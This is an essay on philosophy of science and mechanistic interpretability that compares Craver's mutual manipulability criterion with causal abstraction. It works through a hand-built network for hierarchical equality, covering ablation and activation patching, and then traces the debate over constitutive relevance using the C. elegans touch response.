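# Causal abstraction and mutual manipulability as standards for explaining a neural network by its parts

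## Networks, causal models and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by describing the computations inside it. Researchers identify some of the network's components and describe what each one does. They can pick components that don't affect the behaviour, or pick the right ones and misdescribe what they do, so they need a standard for judging whether an explanation succeeds.

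Mutual manipulability and causal abstraction are candidate standards from different fields. The philosopher Carl Craver developed mutual manipulability with neuroscience in mind. Under this standard, a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour if some change to the part changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the part. Causal abstraction grew out of the formal study of causal models. It requires a hypothesized algorithm and a mapping from the algorithm's variables to components of the network. The algorithm and the network must also agree whenever someone intervenes on both in matching ways. Both standards depend on the notion of an intervention, and neural networks are unusually easy to intervene on.

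### What a feedforward network is

A feedforward network consists of units in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The activations of the first layer are the input, and those of the last layer are the output. Every unit after the first layer takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so a given input always produces the same activations.

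Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab see something of a paradox in explaining neural networks. A network is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone who has the weights knows every causal relation between its components. But working through the arithmetic line by line doesn't show whether the network is robust to a new kind of input or safe to deploy. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, similarly argue that writing out a large language model as a single composite function would be useless for explaining what it does in a specific context. People want a coarser description, in terms they can follow. Coarse descriptions are easy to make up, however, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to the network's internal workings.

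### Hierarchical equality

Much of this literature uses a small task called hierarchical equality as a test case. The input is four objects in two pairs. The correct output is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "false" otherwise. For example, the output is "true" for two triangles followed by two squares, and also for a triangle and a square followed by a square and a pentagon. It is "false" for two triangles followed by a triangle and a square.

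Psychologists have long used versions of the task to study abstract thought, because it requires comparing two relations and not just two objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it while pigeons have not, and that some theorists doubted whether neural networks could learn it in a way that generalizes. Neural networks can learn it in this way if they are given suitable inputs.

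There is an obvious way to solve it: compare the first pair, compare the second pair, then compare the two results. With objects that are just 0 or 1, this becomes a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. Call the inputs A1 to A4. Then:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), which is 1 when the first pair matches
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), which is 1 when the second pair matches
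- C = XNOR(B1, B2), which is 1 when B1 equals B2

For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs, so B1 = 0, and the second pair matches, so B2 = 1. B1 and B2 are unequal, so C = 0. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs differ, so B1 and B2 are both 0. They are equal, so C = 1, even though neither pair matches.

Correct outputs alone don't show that a system works this way. In the 0-or-1 version, C is 1 exactly when the input contains an even number of ones, so a circuit that compared A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, or one that counted the ones, would give the same output on all sixteen inputs. With three or more kinds of object, the regrouped circuit makes mistakes (for example, on triangle, square, triangle, pentagon), which is one reason to experiment with richer inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), for instance, uses a version in which each object is a list of four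 real numbers. Even there, a system could get the right output in some way other than the obvious one, so finding out how it works requires looking at its internal states and changing them.

### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from the values of its parents. The parents of a variable are the other variables that its function depends on. The XNOR circuit is a causal model with seven variables. The parents of B1 are A1 and A2, and the parents of C are B1 and B2. The inputs have no parents, so their values must be set from outside the model. Because the circuit has no loops, the inputs determine the values of all the other variables, which we can find by running the circuit forward, as above.

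A hard intervention fixes a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes by replacing the variable's function with a constant. For example, when the circuit runs on (1, 0, 0, 1), B2 is normally 0. If a hard intervention sets B2 to 1, C compares 0 with 1 and comes out as 0 instead of 1. Changing A3 to 1 would also make B2 equal to 1, but the hard intervention leaves A3 and A4 as they were and cuts their influence on B2, so the change in C can only have come through B2.

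A feedforward network fits the same definition. Each unit is a variable, its parents are the units that feed into it, and its function is the weighted sum followed by the non-linearity. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of thirteen units whose weights they chose by hand so that it solves hierarchical equality on zeros and ones. It has four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four units each (here H1 to H4 and K1 to K4) and one output Y:

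- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1), H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4), H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4), K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2), K3 = ReLU(H1 + H2), K4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
- Y = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4)

The network's answer counts as 1 if Y is zero and as 0 if Y is positive. On the two inputs from before, the activations are:

| Input | H1, H2, H3, H4 | K1, K2, K3, K4 | Y | Answer |
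|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both answers agree with the XNOR circuit. An experimenter can set any of these units to any number and rerun the rest. This takes a few lines of code in a network of any size, though it would be unrealistic in a brain or an economy. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues therefore want to hold claims about a network's structure to a very high standard of experimental testing.

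### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over some set of inputs. It is the counterpart of a lesion study in neuroscience, where losing a function after damage to a region suggests that the region was involved. For example, if H1 is set to zero while the thirteen-unit network runs on (1, 0, 1, 1), all the hidden units drop to zero, Y becomes zero, and the answer flips from 0 to 1.

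The choice of replacement value can change the result of an intervention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a network, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. Under the toy network's formulas above, setting H1 to zero produces a wrong answer on four of the sixteen possible inputs, the ones where X1 is 1 and X2 is 0. The average of H1 over all sixteen inputs is 0.25. Setting H1 to that average leaves those four answers correct but produces wrong answers on eight others, the inputs where the first pair matches. Zero ablation and mean ablation therefore both indicate that H1 matters, but on entirely different inputs.

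A second complication in larger systems is that the rest of the system reacts to an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region stopped the birds singing properly, while permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, a component that moves information between positions in a text, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect of an ablation therefore depends on both the ablated component and how later components respond.

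### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the activation it has on a different input. Because the network actually produces this value, it is a less arbitrary replacement than zero. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two prompts.

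The base is the input the network runs on, and the source is the input that supplies the borrowed activation. For the thirteen-unit network, the correct answer is 0 for both the base (1, 0, 1, 1) and the source (1, 1, 0, 1). Running the network on the base with H1 and H2 set to their source values, both zero, changes the answer to 1, so the network isn't copying the source's answer. It behaves as though the first pair matched, as in the source, and the second pair matched, as in the base. Patching B1 in the XNOR circuit in the same way gives the same result.

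Some authors extend the term "activation patching" to ablation. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patching" as a synonym for "interchange intervention", the term used in the literature on causal abstraction. A common score in that literature is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these interventions on which the network's output agrees with that of a hypothesized algorithm.

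### Phenomenon, part and mechanism

Philosophers of science have a developed account of one kind of explanation that could be built from such experiments. Around 2000, a group now known as the new mechanists argued that much of the explanation in biology consists of finding mechanisms. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gave an influential early definition in terms of organized entities and activities, and many other definitions followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the one now in wide use is deliberately minimal and says that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon.

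The phenomenon is the behaviour of the whole system that needs explaining. In the encyclopedia's example of the greenhouse effect, it is the trapping of the sun's heat in the Earth's atmosphere. The parts include the Earth and the gases around it, and their activities include radiating and absorbing. Organization matters because the same parts arranged differently would not trap heat. The gases have to surround the Earth, let visible sunlight in and absorb the infrared that the Earth emits.

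"Part" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary talk. A part of a mechanism is a working part, one that contributes to the phenomenon being explained, so the mechanism includes only what is relevant to that phenomenon. Suppose someone adds a fourteenth unit to the network above and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The unit has an activation like any other, but it is not part of the mechanism for hierarchical equality. It would be part of the mechanism for a different phenomenon, such as the total amount of activation in the network.

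*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) holds that interpretability researchers ultimately seek mechanistic explanations in this sense. The vocabulary carries over to the network fairly easily. The phenomenon is that the network answers 1 when both pairs match or neither does. The candidate parts are units or groups of units, the activities are what those units compute, and the organization is the pattern of connections between them.

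One can read all of this off the formulas of the thirteen-unit network, but not off the weights of a trained network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) trains a three-layer ReLU network on hierarchical equality, and inspecting the weights of such a network does not show whether it compares the pairs one at a time. Researchers can rely only on interventions there, and it is easy to read too much into the results. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning what it does.

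An intervention can show that a component is relevant without showing what it computes. Setting H1 to zero on (1, 0, 1, 1) flips the answer, so H1 is relevant. But one would expect this flip whether H1 detected that the first pair differs or only that X1 is larger than X2. On (0, 1, 1, 1), where the first pair also differs, setting H1 to zero changes nothing, which rules out the first description. The experiment could distinguish the two descriptions only after somebody had thought of both and found an input for which they imply different results. An explanation of a network by its parts therefore has to identify which components matter to the behaviour and what each of them computes.

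## Craver's test for which parts belong to a mechanism

Craver developed mutual manipulability in the early 2000s and set it out in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). It addresses questions such as how a rat finds its way through a maze. Many things in the rat change while it navigates, and it needs many others to navigate, but most of them don't belong in the explanation.

### Components and everything else

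On Craver's account, a good mechanistic explanation describes everything relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) attributes two main purposes to his criterion. One is to separate what is relevant to the phenomenon from what is not. The other is to establish a kind of relevance, distinct from ordinary causation, that holds between a phenomenon and the parts of its mechanism. Craver calls this constitutive relevance.

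An explanation should leave out background conditions, mere correlates and idle parts. A rat's liver is a background condition for navigation, because the rat couldn't navigate without it but the liver does nothing in particular for navigation. Blood flow is a correlate, because it increases in the brain when people perform a cognitive task. In his book, Craver denies that this increase is part of the mechanism for the task, because people could still perform the task if someone prevented it. The rat's teeth are idle, because they neither affect its navigation nor change with it.

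### The three clauses

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the book's criterion for a part X of a system S. To establish that X's activity is relevant to S's behaviour, it is enough that:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to X's activity changes S's behaviour.
3. Some change to S's behaviour changes X's activity.

The second and third clauses apply only under the conditions the explanation is about. If the question is how healthy rats navigate at room temperature, what happens in a frozen rat doesn't count.

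The changes have to come from ideal interventions, a notion Craver takes from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on a part can affect the behaviour only by changing that part. A drug that silenced a neuron and also relaxed the muscles would not qualify, because the relaxed muscles could account for any change in movement. (Baumgartner and Casini object that no intervention on a whole can be this clean, since it always changes some of the parts as well.)

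Craver also writes the second and third clauses using functions f and g, which the criterion doesn't specify. If the part's activity is set to φ₁, the behaviour takes the value f(φ₁), and if the behaviour is set to ψ₁, the part's activity takes the value g(ψ₁).

### Three kinds of experiment on memory

Neuroscientists test these clauses with interlevel experiments, in which they intervene on a part and measure the whole, or intervene on the whole and measure a part. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) distinguishes three kinds and illustrates them with research on spatial memory in rodents.

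An activation experiment is top-down: the experimenter gets the animal to do whatever needs explaining and records from a part. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky did this in 1971 by putting rats in a maze and recording from neurons in the hippocampus. Some of these neurons fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular location while facing a particular direction. They became known as place cells, and the location where a place cell fires is its place field. In 1993 Wilson and McNaughton showed that such recordings can predict the path a rat takes. But Craver points out that the hippocampal activity and the navigation might both be effects of some common cause, in which case the place cells would contribute nothing to the navigation.

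In an interference experiment, which is bottom-up, the experimenter disables a part and measures what happens to the whole. In 1996, researchers at MIT, Columbia and Caltech deleted a gene for the NMDA receptor in one region of the hippocampus in mice. This receptor lets calcium into a neuron when a signal arrives while the neuron is already active, and the calcium starts a process that strengthens the connection that carried the signal. In the altered mice, these connections no longer strengthened under normal conditions, and the place fields were larger and less sharp. In a pool with a hidden platform, the altered mice swam around at random, while normal mice quickly learned to swim straight to the platform.

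However, deleting a gene could have damaged the cells in other ways or disturbed the organization of the brain around them. In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Ylikoski raises the related worry that the results of gene knockouts in general mix facts about how an animal develops with facts about what its parts do once it has developed.

The third kind of experiment, which Craver's 2002 paper calls additive and his book calls stimulation, is also bottom-up, but the experimenter boosts the part instead of disabling it. In 1999, Tang and colleagues bred mice that, as adults, had more of a form of the NMDA receptor that predominates in young mice. They learned faster than normal adults and remembered for longer. General damage to cells is unlikely to explain better memory, and a common cause can't explain why altering the receptor altered memory. Craver thinks the three kinds of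 experiment support one another because they have different weaknesses, though he considers the additive result open to criticism too.

These experiments don't apply all of Craver's clauses to a single part. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from place cells, while both genetic experiments altered NMDA receptors. Deleting the receptor gene also blurred the place fields, which links the two parts.

### When only one clause holds

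Craver has a separate condition for irrelevance. A part is irrelevant if changing it doesn't change the behaviour and changing the behaviour doesn't change the part. The rat's teeth meet this condition. If changing one affects the other but not the reverse, the part's status is indeterminate.

Such cases are common, and they include both genuine components and things that an explanation should leave out:

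| Experimental result | A component | Not a component |
|---|---|---|
| The part changes with the behaviour, but disabling it makes no difference | One of a person's two kidneys | Increased blood flow during a mental task |
| Disabling the part changes the behaviour, but the part doesn't change with the behaviour | The bottom bracket of a bicycle | The liver of a navigating rat |

The kidney and bracket examples come from Craver and colleagues. Both kidneys regulate the concentration of the blood, but if a surgeon removes one, the other takes over. The bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Nobody can ride a bicycle without the bracket, but pedalling doesn't change it, and stimulating it doesn't drive the bicycle forward. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism depends on stable structures like the bracket.

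They therefore insist that the three clauses are sufficient for relevance but not necessary. They note that the 2007 book states the criterion with "if", never with "only if", and gives counterexamples to the necessary version. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the book doesn't use the criterion this way. Craver's only ground for excluding blood flow is that preventing its increase leaves performance intact. By his own statement of the criterion, that should leave the matter undecided.

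Baumgartner and Casini seem right about the book, because Craver could exclude blood flow on this ground alone only if a part had to pass the bottom-up test. But requiring a part to pass both tests would also exclude the bottom bracket, so it is easier to defend the reading on which passing both is sufficient but not necessary. That reading makes the criterion less useful for criticizing explanations, because failing only one test is never enough to exclude a part. A part that fails both still counts as irrelevant.

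### The same tests on a neural network

Millière and Buckner list ways to intervene on brains, such as drugs that target particular receptors, light that controls genetically modified neurons, and gene knockouts. They argue that a similar approach can uncover causal mechanisms in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* cites Craver among its sources for the idea of a mechanism, and notes that researchers often infer a component's role by ablating, patching or steering it and watching the model's behaviour. Both works compare interventions on brains and networks in general terms, and the comparison extends naturally to Craver's clauses.

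Ablation is an interference experiment. Steering, which usually means adding something to a model's activations, is closer to stimulation. Activation patching can be either, depending on whether the patched-in value is lower or higher than the original. All three are bottom-up tests. They avoid Ylikoski's worry about knockouts because the experimenter intervenes on a trained network whose weights stay fixed.

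For the top-down test, the experimenter changes the input and records the activations. This fits Craver's description of top-down experiments, in which one intervenes on a behaviour by providing the conditions under which the system regularly produces it, such as a maze for a rat. Craver also mentions experiments that suppress the behaviour of the whole and look for changes in the parts, but sets them aside as very rare in neuroscience. In a network, suppressing the behaviour is as easy as producing it, since the experimenter only has to choose an input that doesn't produce it.

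Unit H1 in the thirteen-unit network passes both tests. Setting it to zero changes the answer on four inputs, as described earlier. Changing the input from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1, 1) changes the answer from 1 to 0 and changes H1 from 0 to 1.

Other parts of the network pass only one test. The extra unit with no outgoing weight changes with the input, but no intervention on it can affect the answer. It is like blood flow, except that here the wiring is enough to show this. The network's weights are more like the bottom bracket. Setting the weight from H1 to K1 to zero changes the answer on (1, 0, 1, 1), but no input changes a weight. So the weights can't pass the top-down test, even though they determine everything the network computes. Craver's criterion can classify activations as components, but it doesn't determine whether weights are components.

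The top-down test is also easy to pass. Nearly every unit in a network varies with the input, and all eight hidden units in this one do. Researchers often analyze the recordings further by probing, which means training a separate classifier to predict some property of the input from the activations. This resembles predicting a rat's path from its place cells, and has the same weakness. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Separating components from correlates therefore depends mostly on the bottom-up test.

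As with H1, the result of the bottom-up test can depend on the replacement value. The unit K3 is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches. Setting K3 to 0 doesn't change the answer on any of the sixteen inputs. Setting it to 1, or to its average of 0.5, makes the answer wrong on the four inputs where the first pair matches and the second doesn't. K3 passes because Craver's second clause requires only that *some* change to the part changes the behaviour. But the network would still get all sixteen answers right if both K3 and K4 were deleted, so a part can satisfy the criterion without being needed for the behaviour.

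Craver and colleagues' revised criterion is stricter. It requires a positive result from both an interference experiment and a stimulation experiment, so K3 wouldn't pass if the phenomenon is the network's final answer. (It might if the phenomenon were the exact value of the output unit, which does change when K3 is set to zero.)

They also require the activity produced in bottom-up experiments to be of the same kind as the activity recorded in top-down ones, and in an overlapping range. In one of their examples, brushing a worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron. Brushing never kills it, so the two results together don't show that its firing is part of how brushing leads to cell death. For networks, this condition favours patching over ablation, because a patched value is one that the component takes on some input. It's less clear whether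 setting K3 to 0.5 meets the condition, since that value lies within K3's range but never occurs on these inputs. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two ranges overlap in the right way.

### What a positive result leaves open

A positive result shows only that a part makes a difference to the behaviour under the conditions of the experiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit for language models, where ablation and patching can establish only how an edit affects some measure of behaviour, such as the average change in word probabilities, over a particular set of prompts. Different prompts could give a different result.

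A positive result also doesn't show which variable the part carries, as H1 illustrated earlier. K3 is a less obvious case, because it seems to carry B1, the result of the first comparison in the XNOR circuit, with 0 and 1 swapped. On all sixteen inputs, K3 tracks whether the first pair differs, and it passes Craver's original test. If K3 did carry B1, setting it to 0 while the network runs on (1, 0, 1, 1) should have the same effect as making the first pair match. The second pair already matches, so the answer should change from 0 to 1, but it stays at 0. Setting H1 and H2 to 0 together does change the answer to 1, as in the earlier patching example.

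H1, H2 and K3 all satisfy the three clauses, so the criterion classifies them all only as components. It requires the behaviour to depend on the part in some way, but doesn't specify the function f that describes how. Distinguishing K3 from H1 and H2 taken together requires a hypothesis about what each of them carries, and causal abstraction includes that hypothesis in its standard.

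## The dispute over whether manipulation can reveal constitution

Under Craver's top-down clause, an experimenter must change the behaviour of a whole system and check whether a part changes with it. Several philosophers have argued that no experiment can do this in the way the criterion requires, because changing a whole already changes some of its parts. If they are right, nothing could satisfy the criterion, and the problem extends well beyond awkward cases like the kidney and the bottom bracket.

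The main example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, is how the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* backs up when something touches its head. Biologists have mapped all of the worm's neurons and the connections between them, and they can explain this response from start to finish. Touch-sensitive neurons called ALML and ALMR fire, signals pass through networks of other neurons to motor neurons, and muscles contract. The phenomenon is the whole response, from the touch to the backward movement, and the firing of ALML is a candidate component.

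### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

On Woodward's theory, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while the experimenter holds other relevant variables fixed. The theory therefore depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. Under his 2003 definition, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if:

- I causes X
- I acts as a switch for X's other causes, so that they no longer determine its value
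- every causal path from I to Y goes through X
- I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts along a path bypassing X

These conditions ensure that any change in Y is due to the change in X. The drug that silences a neuron and also relaxes the muscles breaks the third condition. A more selective drug would solve that problem, because the neuron's silence and the muscles' relaxation are separate events. A better instrument would not help with the worm's whole response and the firing of ALML, because one does not happen separately from the other.

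### Why the top-down clause fails

Baumgartner and Gebharter turn this into a proof in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), using two assumptions that most mechanists accept. The first is supervenience: the behaviour of the whole can't change unless the activity of at least one component changes. The reverse doesn't hold, since a neuron might fire slightly faster without affecting the response. The second assumption is that wholes and their parts don't cause each other. Craver and colleagues defend this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who denied that speaking a whole sentence causes the speaker to speak the first half of it. Similarly, the worm's response doesn't cause ALML to fire, because the firing is one stage of the response.

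Now take anything that changes the worm's response, such as a touch on the head. The proof goes as follows:

1. By supervenience, the touch also changes at least one component. Suppose it changes the firing of ALML.
2. Since the touch changes both the response and the firing, Woodward's theory implies that it causes both.
3. It could cause the firing by way of the response, cause the response by way of the firing, or cause each along its own path.
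4. If wholes and parts don't cause each other, only separate paths remain.
5. But then the touch reaches the firing along a path that bypasses the response, so it is not an intervention on the response with respect to the firing.

The argument also applies to manipulations other than touch. Another manipulation might change the response through different components without changing ALML. It could count as an intervention with respect to ALML, but it wouldn't satisfy Craver's clause, which requires ALML to change.

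An intervention that influences its target along two or more paths is called fat-handed. *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2017) extended the argument to the bottom-up clause. Silencing ALML can't change the response through ALML's firing, because a part would then cause the whole. So any intervention that changes both levels is fat-handed, whichever level the experimenter targets.

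If satisfying the criterion is necessary for relevance, nothing has components. If it is only sufficient, the criterion implies nothing absurd, but it never applies. Craver insists on the weaker reading, which protects him from the objections about the kidney and the bottom bracket but doesn't help much here.

Craver and colleagues think the label "fat-handed" obscures the problem. An experimenter can separate the drug's two effects because they are independent possible causes of a change in movement, but nothing could separate the worm's response from all of its own stages. Craver and colleagues also restate the objection without mentioning supervenience. The clause requires an intervention on the response with respect to ALML's firing, but that firing is part of the response, and nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own part. This version is harder to reject because it doesn't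 depend on any disputed theory of how wholes depend on parts.

### Revising the theory of causation

One way to avoid the problem is to accept that wholes and parts cause each other. Bert Leuridan argued in 2012 that anyone who adopts Woodward's theory has to regard constitutive relevance as causation in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this blocks their proof, since the touch could then affect ALML through the response. But it also creates a causal loop between the response and each of its components, with influence passing both ways instantaneously, which most mechanists don't want to call causation.

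Woodward has proposed a different change, which lets an intervention on X reach Y through the variables that X supervenes on. The touch then counts as an intervention on the response. But the amended theory also implies that the response causes ALML to fire, which contradicts the assumption that wholes don't cause their parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter remove the contradiction by requiring that, for X to cause Y, at least one possible intervention must change X strictly before Y changes. Changes in a whole overlap in time with changes in its components, so the whole and its components no longer qualify as cause and effect.

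This makes mutual manipulability consistent, but it also means that mutual manipulability is no longer evidence of constitution. If every manipulation of the response is a common cause of the response and some component, we would expect the two to vary together even if neither constituted the other. A model that includes constitution implies exactly the same correlations as one with only common causes.

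Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, also starts from a conflict between Woodward's theory, Craver's criterion and the arguments against causation between levels. He thinks the conflict is only apparent, and he uses fat-handed interventions to explain relations between levels. On this approach, the touch is a sound experiment because it changes the worm's response and ALML's firing together, which is all that an experiment spanning two levels should be expected to do. This explains how such experiments are possible without causation between levels, but it does not solve Baumgartner and Gebharter's problem about evidence unless something more than joint variation supports constitution.

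### Constitution as the best explanation of a failure

In their 2017 paper, Baumgartner and Casini infer constitution from researchers' failure to change the response without changing any of its components. A common cause could explain any single correlation between the response and its components. But if the two were merely effects of common causes, researchers who kept looking should eventually find a way to change the response alone. Baumgartner and Casini think the best explanation for never finding one is an additional, non-causal dependence, which they identify with constitution. The argument is abductive, meaning that it infers a hypothesis from how well that hypothesis explains the evidence.

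Baumgartner and Casini restate the definition in their 2025 article in the journal *Ergo*. A component is a member of some set of variables that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood:** what the set describes is a spatiotemporal part of the phenomenon.
- **Coupling:** every cause of the phenomenon in the model is a common cause of the phenomenon and at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality:** removing any member would break the coupling.
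- **No De-Coupling:** the coupling survives every expansion of the model.

For the worm, a researcher would touch its head, stimulate neurons, cool it, drug it and so on, and check each time whether the response changes while every variable in the set stays the same. One such case would refute the set, though a variable in it might still belong to a different set that meets the conditions. Failing to find such a case, even after many attempts, would not prove the set correct, because the definition is about all possible causes. Baumgartner and Casini accept this and conclude that no crucial experiment for constitution exists, even under ideal circumstances.

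Their definition has an advantage over every version of Craver's because it gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Both of a person's kidneys count as components because each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not the same one. The bottom bracket doesn't count because it has no causes in common with the bicycle's movement.

The inference to an additional dependence is open to doubt because it relies on Baumgartner and Casini's assumption that a phenomenon supervenes on its components without being identical to them. Craver and colleagues hold that the worm's response is identical to an organized collection of component activities. If so, there is nothing left for an extra relation to explain. Similarly, a sentence can't change without a change in its words or their order, and explaining this doesn't require a special dependence between the sentence and its arranged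 words.

Minimality also seems to cause trouble for mechanisms that work as chains. Whatever changes the worm's response through ALML also changes the muscles further down the chain. Muscle contraction alone could then satisfy Coupling, which would make ALML redundant. Counting only direct common causes would avoid this result. Baumgartner and Gebharter's earlier illustration describes the common causes as direct, but the four conditions as stated in 2025 don't include this restriction.

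### Interventions on the input and the output

The 2021 revision starts from a different diagnosis. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed that experiments between levels concern what lies on the causal path from a phenomenon's input to its output. He concluded that many relations between levels are causal after all. Craver and colleagues adopt his view of the experiments but still reject causation between wholes and parts.

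On their account, a researcher who "intervenes on the worm's response" is touching its head. The touch is the input, the backward movement is the output, and ALML fires between them. These three events are distinct, so interventions on any of them can meet Woodward's conditions. The response is the process that connects them, and no experiment needs to treat it as an additional cause or effect.

Craver and colleagues call their revised criterion matched interlevel experiments. Applied to the worm, it requires three results:

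- When a researcher touches the worm while ALML is silent, the backward movement changes or doesn't happen.
- When a researcher stimulates ALML, the worm moves backward.
- When a researcher touches the worm and it moves backward, ALML fires.

The activity also has to match across the experiments in kind and range, as described earlier. The kinds would differ if a touch made a neuron fire in oscillating bursts but the experimenter stimulated it with a steady train of 80 spikes per second. Researchers could call both "activation", but positive results wouldn't show that the bursts contribute to the movement.

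These experiments are only evidence that ALML's firing is a component. According to Craver and colleagues, it is a component because of its causal betweenness: the touch contributes to producing the firing through one process, and the firing contributes to producing the movement through another. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined causal betweenness in terms of probabilities in 1956, but Craver and colleagues don't, because an intermediate step can make an outcome less likely. If a shot is deflected towards the referee, making a goal less likely, and then goes in off his head, the deflection still lies between the kick and the goal. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no complete account of production, and that mechanisms which work by inhibition make one harder to give.

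The criterion is sufficient but not necessary because it describes only one kind of evidence for constitution, not constitution itself. A researcher might instead learn that a neuron lies between the touch and the movement from the timing of its activity or from a wiring diagram. And an experiment that finds no effect doesn't settle whether a part is a component, as the kidney example showed.

This answers the original objection, since none of the three experiments has to be fat-handed if all are ordinary causal experiments on distinct events, as they are here. Whether they still provide any evidence about constitution remains open.

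### The 2025 reply

Baumgartner and Casini grant that the revised criterion avoids impossible interventions, but they argue that the interventions it allows don't change the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is a relation between touches and movements, then touching the worm changes only the input. Changing the phenomenon would mean altering which movements follow which touches, for instance by rewiring the worm's brain. The experiments therefore reveal only causal links, and constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation.

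They are right about what the experiments reveal, and Craver and colleagues themselves say that constitutive relevance "amounts to a kind of causal mediation". The new account offers less than the 2007 book did, but that doesn't make it false. It can still distinguish the claim that ALML's firing causes the backward movement from the claim that the firing is part of the response. Experiments support the causal claims, and the part-whole claim follows from defining the response as everything that happens between its endpoints. Anyone who wants a further relation has to deny that the response is identical to the organized activities, which is the assumption already in dispute.

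A more damaging complaint is that matched interlevel experiments can identify components but can't rule anything out, whereas the 2007 book also gave a condition for declaring a part irrelevant. If a scientist's explanation includes something that fails the tests, we can't conclude that it isn't a component. Aizawa asks whether Craver and colleagues mean the criterion to describe actual scientific practice or only to list jointly sufficient conditions. On the weaker reading, it can't separate good explanations from bad ones, which was its original purpose. The thesis about betweenness fares better because it implies that anything not causally between the touch and the movement isn't a component, and causal modelling has standard tests for betweenness.

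Baumgartner and Casini reply that "causally between" has no clear meaning that fits the criterion. If it means only that ALML lies on some causal path from touch to movement, two of the three experiments would be enough and matching would serve no purpose. But Craver and colleagues' remarks about production suggest a stricter reading, on which the touch must be able to influence the movement through ALML in at least one situation. Against this reading, Baumgartner and Casini have a counterexample. They state it in abstract variables, but it is easier to follow with an imaginary worm whose nervous system works differently at three temperatures. In this worm, ALMR fires exactly when something touches the head, and the rest depends on the temperature:

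| Temperature | ALML fires | The worm moves backward |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | always | if ALML and ALMR both fire |
| Mild | only if stimulated | if ALML fires |
| Warm | if something touches the head | if ALMR fires |

If a researcher silences ALML in a cold worm, a touch no longer makes the worm move, so the first result is positive. Stimulating ALML makes a mild worm move. Touching a warm worm makes it move, and ALML fires. ALML is only ever on or off, so the activities match, and ALML meets the whole criterion. But the touch doesn't influence the movement through ALML at any temperature, because the touch doesn't affect ALML in the cold and mild worms, and ALML doesn't affect the movement in the warm worm.

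The counterexample refutes the criterion as written, but it depends on changing the temperature between experiments. If the researcher has to run all three experiments at the same temperature, ALML fails the criterion at any temperature. In the cold, a worm with ALML firing doesn't move without a touch. At a mild temperature, the worm doesn't move when touched, so there is no movement for silencing ALML to prevent. In the warm, silencing ALML makes no difference.

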